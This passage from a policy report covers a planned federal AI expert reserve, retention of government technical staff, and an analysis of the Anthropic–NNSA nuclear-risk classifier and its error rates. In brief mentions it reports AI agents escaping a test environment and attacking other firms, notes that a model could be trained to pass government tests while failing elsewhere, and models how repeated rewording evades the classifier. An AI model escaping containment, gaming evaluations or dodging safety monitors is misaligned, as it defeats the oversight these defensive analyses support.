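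### The Strategic Reserve

The reserve would meet a different need from Tech Force, whose fellows are full-time employees working on planned projects. Reserve members would stay in their ordinary jobs until the government called on them. In section 5(b) of NSPM-11, Trump gave OPM's director 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of AI experts from outside government who would support federal work on AI national security issues "as needed".

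OPM does not appear to have published anything about the reserve since then. It may have internal plans, and the wording requires so little that OPM could have met the deadline by holding a meeting. The White House fact sheet goes further by referring to "establishing" a reserve of top experts, but there is no public evidence that the reserve has any members.

Trump directed OPM to coordinate with the Secretary of Homeland Security and consult the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and several White House offices. He did not include the Commerce Department, even though it houses CAISI, the agency that works most closely with frontier developers on testing. Homeland Security's prominent role could also hurt recruitment, because the department has a poor reputation among some company researchers.

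Outside readers disagree about how much section 5(b) achieves. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes it as official recognition that the government needs surge capacity for national security. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises government contractors, points out that the memorandum does not explain how the reserve will work. The firm asks on what terms the government would get access to companies' staff and proprietary knowledge, and how voluntary participation would be. A company with large defence contracts might find it hard to refuse a request for engineers. Both readings are reasonable, but a company would want the firm's questions answered before it let its staff join.

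### Earlier proposals for a civilian reserve

In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps, modelled on the military reserves. Civilian technologists would have worked for the government for at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. Congress did not create the corps, and a House bill based on the proposal did not become law. The reasons are poorly documented, but the corps would have needed new legislation, yearly funding, and employers willing to lose staff for more than seven working weeks a year.

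Mahmood's *Tech Force Reserve*, proposed in March 2026, would not need a new law. Members would serve part-time as special government employees and keep their private jobs. He wants Congress to authorise $100 million for pay and clearances in a Pentagon pilot, and says the defence secretary could start a smaller one immediately. Like the commission's corps, it would mainly supply part-time workers for ordinary projects. It also would not resolve company researchers' conflicts of interest.

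O'Brien and colleagues designed their *National AI Reserve Corps* for crises. Its members would come from companies, universities and nonprofits, and would get their clearances before a crisis. The study also recommends more use of advance contracts, including "zero-hour" ones that guarantee no minimum amount of work. NSPM-11 is closest to this version, since it mentions outside talent and support as needed. But Trump left out the advance clearances that would make a crisis reserve faster than ordinary hiring.

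A crisis reserve is also harder to defend in a budget. The commission's part-time staff would have produced some work every year, while a crisis team might go several years without being called. Officials would still have to pay for clearances and training, with little to show Congress except that the team was ready.

### What a reserve has to settle in advance

If a company's AI agents escaped from a test environment in 2027 and attacked other firms, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, an agency might ask for 20 reserve members to arrive within two days. Whether they did would depend almost entirely on arrangements made long before the request.

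Clearances take longest, and OPM would have to decide which agencies sponsor people who may never work for them. Some members might need an Energy Department clearance as well as a Pentagon one. Top Secret clearances for 200 members would cost at least $1 million, a modest sum for the government. Some members could work without a clearance. METR and Redwood wrote their reports on the July attack as outside organisations, so a reserve might keep a second group for unclassified work, and that group could include non-citizens.

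Employers also have to agree beforehand, ideally in writing, to release named people at short notice. The company at the centre of an incident will want to keep its own engineers. Its competitors have engineers with the right skills, but the company may object to their reading its logs. Federal law protects military reservists' jobs when the armed forces call them up, and in 2022 Congress extended that protection to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's disaster reservists. Members of an AI reserve would probably need a similar law, because a manager's promise gives them little protection after that manager changes jobs.

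Pay is easier to arrange, since companies can keep paying members who serve as special government employees. Independent researchers have no employer to pay them and would need a government daily rate. The agreement should also specify who pays for training time, because a company may be willing to pay during an emergency but much less willing in a quiet year.

An engineer who shuts down a system in a hurry may damage it, so reserve members will want to know who is liable. If a federal employee causes an accident in the course of official work, the claim generally goes against the government instead of the employee. Contractors do not normally have this protection. A formal appointment, even an unpaid one, would therefore be safer for members than an informal request for help. The appointment would also need to cover trade secrets, since a member might have to use her employer's private methods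 or see another company's.

Exercises would show whether this works. A useful exercise would have OPM call members without warning, give them accounts and the logs of a simulated incident, and time how long they took to find the cause. OPM would also learn how many employers kept their promises. Each day of practice would count towards the 130-day limit for special government employees, but a week a year would leave plenty of days for a real emergency.

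Finally, someone must have the authority to call up the members. NSPM-11 does not specify whether that is OPM, Homeland Security, the agency with the problem or the White House, and it sets no threshold for a call-up. It defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or lost data in AI systems, whether deliberate or accidental, but the public text never uses the term again. An agent that performs well but attacks the wrong target might not fit the definition. The Super Intelligence Force could settle both the authority and the threshold in its report on risks and standards, since Kupor is one of its vice chairs.

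## What makes technical staff stay or leave?

Most of the roughly 20,000 technology workers who left the federal government in 2025 took a deferred resignation offer, retired early or moved to another job, according to FEDmanager's *Trump Administration Makes Tech Push as Agencies Lose Around 20,000 Tech Workers*. Employees who accepted deferred resignation agreed to leave and stayed on the payroll until a set date. These figures provide little evidence about why people left.

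OPM counted about 317,000 departures across the government in 2025, and Kupor called 92% of them voluntary, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. "Voluntary" departures include both an engineer who resigned because she expected to be dismissed and one who left for a better job. "I don't know anyone who wanted to leave," a former senior CISA official said, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

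GAO found that probationary staff, who are usually in their first year or two and are easier to dismiss, left at a higher rate than the workforce as a whole (Bogardus, 2026, *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit*). Many recently hired AI specialists would have been on probation, but none of these sources gives a separate departure rate for people who test or secure AI models.

### What staff say

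The evidence on why technical staff stay or leave is mostly their own accounts. Several CISA employees told Cybersecurity Dive that extra pay was a big part of why they had stayed. They spoke anonymously while that pay was under threat, so they had reason to stress its importance. Departing staff at the Defense Digital Service blamed DOGE rather than their salaries.

Access to frontier models and computing power probably matters too. Many of the federal AI staff surveyed lacked these tools, but the survey does not show that anyone resigned over it. There is even less evidence on technical managers or promotion for engineers who don't want to manage people. Both could plausibly affect a model tester, who may have to choose between staying junior and giving up testing.

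### Retention bonuses

CISA's retention pay programme was the largest described here for civilian cyber staff, but nobody can tell whether it worked. Its predecessor agency created the bonuses in 2015 for people likely to leave for better-paid private jobs. MeriTalk reported that eligible employees received an extra 10% of salary for the duties of their post, or 20 to 25% for unusual skills. *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that the programme covered nearly half the agency by late 2025.

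The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general audited the programme and found that CISA had paid more than $138 million between 2020 and 2024 without keeping records of who received it. Smalley also reported $1.4 million in questionable back pay to 348 employees in *DHS inspector general*. Some people without critical cyber skills were getting $21,000 to $25,000 a year. Without a list of recipients, the auditors could not have checked whether recipients stayed longer than their colleagues.

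The auditors also found 240 recipients in support offices whose jobs were not directly related to cybersecurity. One employee objected that people who write cyber strategy or warn the public about ransomware need to understand the subject. Another said that people with no connection to cyber work had abused the programme. An AI testing centre would have the same problem deciding whether a project manager or a biologist should get a bonus meant for AI engineers.

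CISA responded by planning to end the bonuses by 30 September 2026 and use the Cyber Talent Management System instead, a separate Homeland Security scheme that can pay salaries above the usual federal cap. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that staff could not transfer directly into it and had to compete for their jobs again. One of the publication's sources said more than 70% of the agency's Cybersecurity Division was receiving the bonus. An engineer with a $150,000 salary and a 25% bonus would lose $37,500 a year if she failed to transfer.

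The Army has a better financial case for bonuses. Replacing a soldier qualified for one of its most specialised cyber roles costs about $400,000, while the retention bonus is $92,000 over six years, according to C4ISRNET's *Military's special pay keeps cyber experts from jumping ship* (2022), which draws on a GAO report. Some recipients would have stayed anyway. On these figures, the Army breaks even if 23 of every 100 recipients stay because of the bonus. The published figures do not show whether that many do.

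### Special pay rates and the Pentagon's cyber system

A special salary rate raises pay for everyone in a hard-to-fill occupation. It is more predictable than a bonus, but it costs more because it also goes to people who never meant to leave. In 2016, Congress gave the Pentagon a similar power when it created the Cyber Excepted Service, a civilian personnel system with more freedom over hiring and pay.

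The Pentagon has to show that existing pay is too low before it makes a permanent market-based increase. *DoD Cyber Excepted Service Labor Market Analysis* (Knapp, Beaghley and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study of seven high-priority cyber roles, treats high turnover or trouble filling vacancies as signs of a persistent shortage. This test is sensible for a large occupation, but it would work badly for a centre with 20 model testers. Three resignations there in a year would mean 15% turnover, yet could easily happen by chance.

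Agencies also need to count staff by the work they do. GAO told Congress that tracking military cyber staff by work role would help the services find and fix shortages in the teams assigned to Cyber Command. Similarly, an agency that lists its AI testers only as IT specialists would not be able to tell from its records how many testers it has.

The Pentagon's own description of the system, DoW CIO's *Cyber Excepted Service (CES) Personnel System*, calls it robust and points to its use at Cyber Command and other organisations. Congress widened eligibility again in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Wide use shows that managers find the system convenient, but not that their staff stay longer.

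The system can also make it hard to change jobs within government. Some employees with permanent appointments in it cannot move to the competitive service without applying as if they had never worked for the government, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon asks Congress for new tools to attract, retain cyber talent* (2026). In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to remove this barrier across the department. Without this change, an engineer might turn down a well-paid cyber post because it could limit her later choices, or leave government when she only wanted to change offices.

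### Career tracks and the right to return

A technical career track lets engineers rise in pay and rank while still doing technical work. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes AI tracks that would include both civilians and uniformed staff and let them move between posts without losing career progress. Protecting that progress might help most in the military, where officers often change jobs. But the proposal is untested, and a new job title would do little for a tester who still had no access to current models.

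Time in industry could let staff refresh their skills without leaving government for good. The Pentagon's cyber workforce board chose to rotate staff through existing exchanges, including one with industry, under a quota (DoD 2025). People on an exchange keep their government jobs, while someone who resigns to join a company may have to repeat the whole hiring process to come back. LawAI's proposal to let former Tech Force fellows return without open competition would shorten that process, though the agency would still need a vacancy and the fellow would still need a valid clearance.

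### Departures at the testing, cyber and defence offices

NIST's workforce shrank by 15% after Trump returned to office, and the Energy Department's by 17%, compared with about 10% for the federal civilian workforce, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). The science agencies it covered lost the most people in administration and programme management, so the percentages overstate the loss of scientists. But they may understate total losses, since NASA's recorded loss doubled from 12% to 24% when OPM added one more month of data, according to an update to Zhang's *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (2026).

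CAISI's trouble has been turnover in its leadership. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that while Burns was still onboarding, the department instead picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

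Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By then the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. The three senior staff the White House planned to move in October were to report to those officials. CNA reported that a White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. Closer contact with the White House might speed up decisions, but a CAISI evaluator could reasonably wonder who sets her priorities and whether that person will still be there next year.

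About 1,000 people left CISA in the first months of Trump's second term. Around 600 took a second buyout offer, and nearly all its senior officials had gone by June 2025, according to an internal memo cited by IBTimes UK. Mark Montgomery, who directs a cyber policy advisory group, called the departures "just kind of a jailbreak" and said people had left at random from different jobs, in Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). More left during a 76-day shutdown of Homeland Security, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*. By June 2026 the agency was on its third acting director.

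CISA lost some knowledge that very few people held. David Stern, the driving force behind its ransomware warnings, was among those who left. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Democrats in Congress asked GAO to examine the effects of the cuts and wrote that little was known about how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge.

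There is no comparable public figure for the spring 2025 departures from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, so it is unclear whether the office lost a larger share of its staff than CISA did.

### The case for the cuts, and their effect on recruitment

Trump officials accused CISA of censorship in its work on misinformation, and the administration argues that a smaller agency can concentrate on defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. OPM made a broader version of this argument when it credited the hiring freeze with keeping resources on legal duties and the president's priorities. Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to lead CISA and the security chief at Palantir, told senators that more money does not necessarily mean more security, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*.

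Those reasons for closing particular programmes don't explain why an agency meant to focus on network defence would open its buyouts to network defenders. The administration has since changed course on staffing. On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles, expected more than 400 others in the coming months, and had waived its hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Six days earlier, senators had heard at a hearing that CISA was still nearly 1,000 people below its January 2025 level. If that figure already included the 200, the planned hires would fill less than half of the gap.

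For fiscal 2027, the administration has proposed cutting CISA's budget by $385 million and eliminating about 867 posts. Congress may refuse, but a candidate deciding whether to leave a company job would see that the agency is recruiting while the administration proposes to cut its jobs.

Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, has predicted that CISA will struggle to win people back after officials publicly criticised the agency and pushed staff out. Still, Tech Force's 35,000 expressions of interest show that many people want federal technical jobs. The damage may be greater among experienced specialists, who have more to lose. The Burns case adds a risk for researchers at frontier companies, who could give up their jobs and shares and then lose their government posts because of their old employer. If that risk deters them, CAISI can't easily recruit elsewhere, because only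 a few companies have the people it needs.

The cuts have also weakened OPM, which is supposed to help with recruitment. Its headcount fell by 35%, or 1,052 people, between December 2024 and March 2026, and GAO found that the changes had reduced its institutional knowledge and capacity.

### The British institute's budget

The Associated Press puts the UK AI Security Institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's. The larger budget could pay for more evaluators and computing power, and steadier funding might make jobs there feel safer. But the comparison does not show how much British evaluators earn or whether they stay longer.

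Congress could legally give CAISI as much money, and companies can already give it access to their models. Pay is harder to change because federal limits would still apply. An exemption for AI evaluators would have a precedent, though, because Congress let Homeland Security, also a civilian agency, pay specialists in its cyber talent system more than the usual cap.

### From government to AI companies

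On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had appointed former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll as senior counsellor for national security modernisation. He will advise the company's leaders and help its teams understand what national security organisations need, according to Reuters' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026). Driscoll said he wanted to help the United States and its allies use AI responsibly.

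He had resigned earlier in the year after months of tension with Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, so OpenAI did not lure him out of government. The Army had already lost his experience, and some of it may now help OpenAI build systems that soldiers can use safely. An engineer who has never worked with the Army might not realise, for example, that a unit could lose its connection to a model during an operation.

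The move could also give OpenAI a commercial advantage over competitors without a former Army Secretary on staff. A former secretary knows how the service sets its priorities and which officials influence a purchase. The permanent ban in section 207 doesn't by itself stop him from giving colleagues general advice about how the Army buys.

Driscoll was a political leader, so we can learn little from his case about what happens when a model tester leaves. A tester would know which questions the government asks and where its tests are weak. She could not lawfully reveal classified results, but her general experience could still help a company prepare for the next evaluation. She might use it to build better safeguards, or to train a model that passes the test but fails in similar situations. After she left, the agency would need to change some of its questions and would have one fewer person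 to write new ones.

Agencies and companies learn the most about each other when people move in both directions. A company benefits as soon as it hires a former official, but the agency recovers what it lost only if she returns or someone with similar experience replaces her. Under current rules on shareholdings and security clearances, moving from an agency to a company is much easier than moving back.

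### Long careers or short tours?

Short tours bring in people with recent experience of frontier models, but clearance delays reduce the number of staff at a centre who can do classified work. Suppose a centre has 20 testers, all on two-year tours with staggered starts, and each waits a year for a Top Secret clearance. Ten would leave every year, and only ten could do classified work at any one time.

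Now suppose that 12 of the centre's 20 staff are permanent and already cleared, and eight are on tours. Only four of the eight would be waiting for clearances, so 16 people could do classified work, and four would finish their tours each year. If some former fellows came back with valid clearances, even more people could do classified work. Permanent staff with no ties to a company could also test any developer's model, while the fellows build tools or study older systems.

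A tester who joined an agency in 2020 and never left could be badly out of date by 2026. Exchanges with companies would help, although a tester just back from one company might have to avoid working on its models for a while. Agencies could reasonably have permanent staff choose the tests, keep the records of past results and supervise classified work, and use temporary tours for skills that change quickly.

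The core has to be secure enough for people to plan a career in it. Retention pay alone cannot provide that security. CISA paid bonuses to most of its main cyber division, yet a change of administration still emptied many of its posts. Congress could help by setting out the testing work in law and funding it for several years at a time. A new administration could still change the leadership, but would find it harder to abandon the work.

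## How did Anthropic and the nuclear security agency build a safeguard together?

In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) worked together on safety while their staff stayed in their own jobs. NNSA specialists tested whether Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, could help someone make a nuclear weapon. The two organizations then developed a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, to separate concerning conversations about nuclear matters from benign ones. The classifier was already running on some of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it in August 2025.

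Anthropic supplied the models and engineers, and NNSA supplied people who already understood nuclear weapons. Nobody had to leave a company, sell shares or join the civil service to take part. Deciding what each side could show the other was harder than staffing the project.

### A year of red teaming

Anthropic dates its formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024. Red teaming began that April, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet and was later able to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme that ran until February 2025.

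The testers used Claude in a Top Secret environment, which Anthropic prepared through its existing partnership with the cloud company Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before. When a weapons specialist questions an ordinary commercial chatbot, the company has a record of her questions, and those questions can reveal secrets. In a closed environment, she can ask freely and compare the answers with what she knows from classified work.

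The project began as a voluntary arrangement. Six months later, in NSM-25, President Biden gave the Energy Department 120 days to seek a way to test models rapidly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. NSM-25 is no longer in force, but according to the Department of Energy's undated web page *AI*, NNSA leads this kind of testing for the whole government.

Anthropic depended on NNSA for its knowledge of the nuclear risk. In a 2025 system card, a safety report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that it ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. NNSA gave it only "high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic does not publish the results.

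The same system card gives much more detail about biological weapons. It describes a trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire one. Those with internet access alone scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. No comparable figure for nuclear weapons is public, so outsiders can't tell whether NNSA found a serious danger in Claude or almost none.

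### From a list of warning signs to a classifier

After a year of testing, the partners began working on safeguards. NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that a conversation may be about developing weapons rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic explained in its August 2025 announcement that NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to receive it. NNSA could therefore share some of what its specialists had learned without revealing the secrets behind it.

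The list is not public. Searching for suspicious words would not be enough, because a physics student and someone interested in weapons would both use words like "uranium" and "centrifuge". Both might start by asking why power stations use low-enriched uranium, but the person interested in weapons might then ask about much higher enrichment. A useful classifier therefore has to take account of how the conversation develops.

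Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the indicators into a classifier that can label conversations as they happen. The company compares it to an email spam filter. To test it, Anthropic generated hundreds of prompts, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. Anthropic sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the agency's comments and repeated the process.

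NNSA's part was essential because a software engineer may not know whether an odd question about metallurgy is innocent. But in its account, Anthropic doesn't mention keeping back any prompts for a final test. If the published results came from prompts already used to improve the classifier, they probably make it look better than it is.

### How synthetic prompts protected both sides

The most direct test of the classifier would have been to have weapons specialists grade its labels on real conversations, but that would have required Anthropic to give its users' chats to a government agency. NNSA could instead have supplied the questions its testers had asked in the Top Secret environment, though some of those were presumably classified.

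The partners used synthetic data, meaning conversations made up for the test, so that NNSA could assess the results without reading any user's messages and Anthropic could build the test without seeing classified material. NNSA provided example prompts that it was free to share, and Anthropic used them to generate many more. The final set had over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

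This solution also limited what each side could check. Anthropic can't know what NNSA left off the list for being too secret, so the classifier may miss a line of questioning that only a weapons designer would recognise as dangerous. NNSA can confirm that the classifier works on invented prompts, but it can't see users' conversations and has to take Anthropic's word for how well the classifier works on them.

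### What the test results show

In the test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic called the results preliminary and published only the rates, not the number of prompts behind them.

The classifier labelled 5.2% of the concerning prompts as harmless, but some press reports got this backwards. Firstpost's *How US built new tool to stop AI from making nuclear weapons* (2025) states that it wrongly labelled 5.2% of queries as dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally made a similar mistake and later corrected it. The difference matters because a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a missed conversation could help someone build a weapon.

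The missing numbers can be estimated from the published rates. (The figures in the rest of this section are calculations unless a source is named.) All the errors were missed concerning prompts. The overall error rate of 3.8% must therefore equal the miss rate of 5.2% multiplied by the share of prompts that were concerning:

3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

Because the published figures are rounded, the true share of concerning prompts could be from about 71% to 75%. In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been concerning and 81 benign, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12 of the concerning prompts.

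About 80 benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of benign nuclear conversations, its chance of handling 80 of them without a false alarm is (1 − *f*)⁸⁰. That chance is 5% when *f* is about 3.7%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score is still consistent with a true false-positive rate of nearly 4%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

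The 94.8% detection rate is also uncertain. It was measured on about 219 concerning prompts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 91% to 97%. That interval applies only if real misuse resembles the test prompts, which Anthropic described as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges. Someone who splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces would probably be harder to catch.

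Rewording a dangerous question many times is more likely to defeat a tool that blocks answers than one that monitors users. Suppose a user rewords a question 20 times, and each version independently has a 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that at least one version gets through is about 66%, which would be a serious weakness if blocking the answer were the only defence. But the classifier would also flag about 19 of the 20 attempts. Anthropic describes the classifier as a monitor within a wider set of safeguards, so the company would very likely notice this user, though perhaps after the user had received an answer.

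The headline accuracy figure is the least informative of the three because it depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas almost all real conversations are benign. A program that labelled every real conversation benign could be more than 99.9% accurate while missing every concerning one.

### Why most flags could still be false

The rarity of real misuse also makes false alarms a bigger problem than the test suggests. Nobody has published how often people try to use Claude to develop nuclear weapons, so the following example assumes a rate of one conversation in 100,000. If Anthropic checked 10 million conversations, 100 would be real misuse, and a classifier with a 94.8% detection rate would flag about 95 of them. The number of false flags depends on the false-positive rate:

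| False-positive rate | False flags | Real cases flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 95 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 99 of every 100 flags would be false. If misuse were ten times as common, about 91 of every 100 would still be false.

The table may be too pessimistic because it applies the same false-positive rate to every conversation, and a nuclear classifier should rarely flag a recipe or a spreadsheet. Suppose only one conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear matters, and the classifier never raises a false alarm about anything else. A false-positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary nuclear conversations would then produce about ten false flags alongside the 95 real ones. A rate of 3.7% would produce more than 360, so most flags would again be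 wrong. The rate on ordinary nuclear conversations is therefore the one to measure, and the test included only about 80 of them.

### What happened on real traffic

Anthropic deployed the classifier experimentally on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic. It soon found false alarms of a kind the test had not produced. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic acknowledged that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic prompts don't capture well.

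A second stage of review, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, corrected these mistakes by examining several flagged conversations together. A single question about a country's bomb programme may look suspicious, but its purpose is clearer when many other flagged conversations discuss the same day's news. Anthropic said the extra context allowed this stage to correctly identify the exchanges as harmless.

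A second stage of this kind could make the classifier much more useful. In the example with 10,000 false flags and 95 real ones, suppose the review removes 99% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the real ones. About 100 false flags and 90 real ones would remain, few enough for people to read. Anthropic has not published the actual rates for its review. Grouping conversations could also lead the review to dismiss a real attempt made during a week of nuclear news along with the harmless discussions around it.

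Anthropic gave one example of the classifier catching concerning content after deployment. The classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of the company's own red teamers, who were testing Claude and did not know the classifier was running. This was a fairer test than one the testers had prepared for. However, Anthropic did not report how many prompts they tried or how many the classifier missed, and they were professional testers, not people hiding a real weapons project.

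The evidence shows that the classifier can catch some concerning conversations and that a second review can remove some false alarms. Anthropic's conclusion that the classifier works well on real traffic is stronger than the evidence supports. Missed conversations aren't flagged, so it is very hard to tell from deployment how many there are.

### Is the project aimed at the right danger?

Critics of the red teaming can object that a model never trained on nuclear secrets is unlikely to reveal any. If NNSA's specialists asked Claude for classified design details and got nothing useful, the result may reflect Claude's training data more than the risk from AI. A later model might work out the same details from published physics, and NNSA would have had no warning from the earlier result.

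This is a good reason not to treat one round of tests as proof that a model is safe. A model might also be dangerous without knowing any secrets. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work, according to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*. Nobody built the weapon, so the design was never shown to work. Still, the case suggests that testers should test how well a model can find and combine public information. NNSA's specialists can judge that because they know which combinations are important.

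The objection also applies less to the classifier than to the red teaming. The classifier is meant to detect signs that a user is trying to develop a weapon, and those signs are worth noticing even if Claude can't answer the user's question.

A different concern is that working with AI companies could expose government data. *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), argues that giving AI models access to sensitive nuclear data creates a new risk of weapons proliferation. It also points to the poor security of commercial language models. The argument is about companies using AI to write reactor licensing documents, which would require a model to process a lot of technical information. NNSA gave Anthropic much less for the classifier: a list of indicators, some example prompts, and general feedback on test results.

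Even so, an adversary who stole the list would learn which questions to avoid, and perhaps which steps in building a weapon NNSA considers most revealing. A more detailed list would probably produce a better classifier but do more damage if it leaked, and NNSA has to weigh these effects each time it updates the list.

Some nuclear security experts question whether knowledge is the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The specialists there were most worried about the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The forum's *Research Update* (2026) describes access to high-quality material, not dangerous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. It suggests that testing and strengthening security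 at nuclear sites may be more useful than focusing on what AI models can do.

If the forum is right, the classifier covers one of the less important steps. A group planning a theft might ask Claude about transport schedules, building layouts or the staff of a particular plant. A classifier built around signs of weapons development could easily miss those questions.

The classifier could still help, because a group that obtained the material would also need a design. Nuclear facilities rely on several independent barriers so that one failure is not disastrous, and monitoring AI conversations could add another at fairly low cost. Knowledge may also be a bigger obstacle for a government that has its own material. But such a government could run a freely available model on its own computers, where Anthropic's classifier could not monitor the conversation.

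### Have other companies adopted the method?

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

No other company appears to have announced that it has done so. Five months after Anthropic's announcement, the Frontier Model Forum listed classifiers as one possible safeguard, alongside removing certain information from models and putting less sensitive information online. It did not report that any of its members had adopted a classifier, and it treated shared methods for testing nuclear risks as future work. A company might use a similar classifier without saying so, to avoid helping people get around it, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence that no other company uses one.

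Copying the method may be harder than the spokesperson suggested. The software is probably the easy part for a frontier AI company, which would also need specialists to check the labels and either NNSA's list of indicators or its own. NNSA would have to find staff time for each new partner and trust each one with the list. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the Energy Department was reviewing all its uses of Anthropic's technology, so NNSA might also have to reconsider its partnership with the company.

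A company can do part of the work without NNSA. For its o1 model, OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics, screened for relevant experience in industry and government. They questioned a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. This gave OpenAI expert advice about what the model could do without safeguards, but not a list of indicators from the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. A company working this way would have to rely on its own specialists to decide which questions to worry about.

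There also appears to be no published independent test of Anthropic's classifier. NNSA's check of the labels is the closest thing to one, but NNSA helped build the tool and checked it on prompts Anthropic had generated. An outside team could write its own prompts, including ones that disguise their purpose, and ask NNSA to label them before running the classifier on them. It would also need thousands of ordinary nuclear questions from students, engineers and people following the news. Publishing the individual prompts might help someone evade the classifier, but the team could safely publish how many of each kind it used and how many the classifier got wrong.

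## What other forms does joint testing and research take?

Agencies and AI companies also work together on testing unreleased models, protecting models from theft, and research led by universities. Few of these arrangements have publicly produced anything as concrete as the nuclear classifier. Most use one of four kinds of legal agreement, which differ in who pays, who owns the results and what the partners may publish.

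### Four legal instruments

A *voluntary testing agreement* is typically a memorandum of understanding in which a developer lets government staff test a model. The developer can release the model whatever the testers find, because the agreement is not a licence. The agency gets free early access but can't compel the developer to hand over its next model.

A *cooperative research and development agreement*, or CRADA, covers research that a federal laboratory and a company do together. Congress created CRADAs in 1986. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it may not give the company money. The company normally keeps what its own employees invent. It can also choose an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to inventions that the laboratory's employees make under the agreement.

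An *other transaction agreement* lets the two sides negotiate almost every term. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, was a prototype agreement of this type. The Pentagon can buy the finished system without another competition if it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds. A company doing safety research under such an agreement may therefore also be working towards a sale.

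In a *strategic partnership project*, an outside party hires a national laboratory. An AI company could pay Los Alamos to test a model using specialists and facilities that no private firm has. The laboratory must charge the full cost and cannot compete directly with private firms. But the laboratory could be less independent when the company whose model it tests is also its customer.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who owns the results | What the partners may publish | How it ends |
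|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreement | Each side covers its own costs | Company keeps the model; agency keeps its tests | Whatever they agree, excluding company secrets | Usually when either side wishes |
| CRADA | Both contribute; the company may also pay the laboratory | Each side owns its own inventions; the government has a free licence for its own use | Whatever they agree; some results can stay confidential for up to five years | Usually on written notice, often 30 days |
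| Other transaction | Negotiable; the agency often pays | Negotiable | Negotiable; the Pentagon can shield company submissions from information requests for five years | On completion, or as negotiated |
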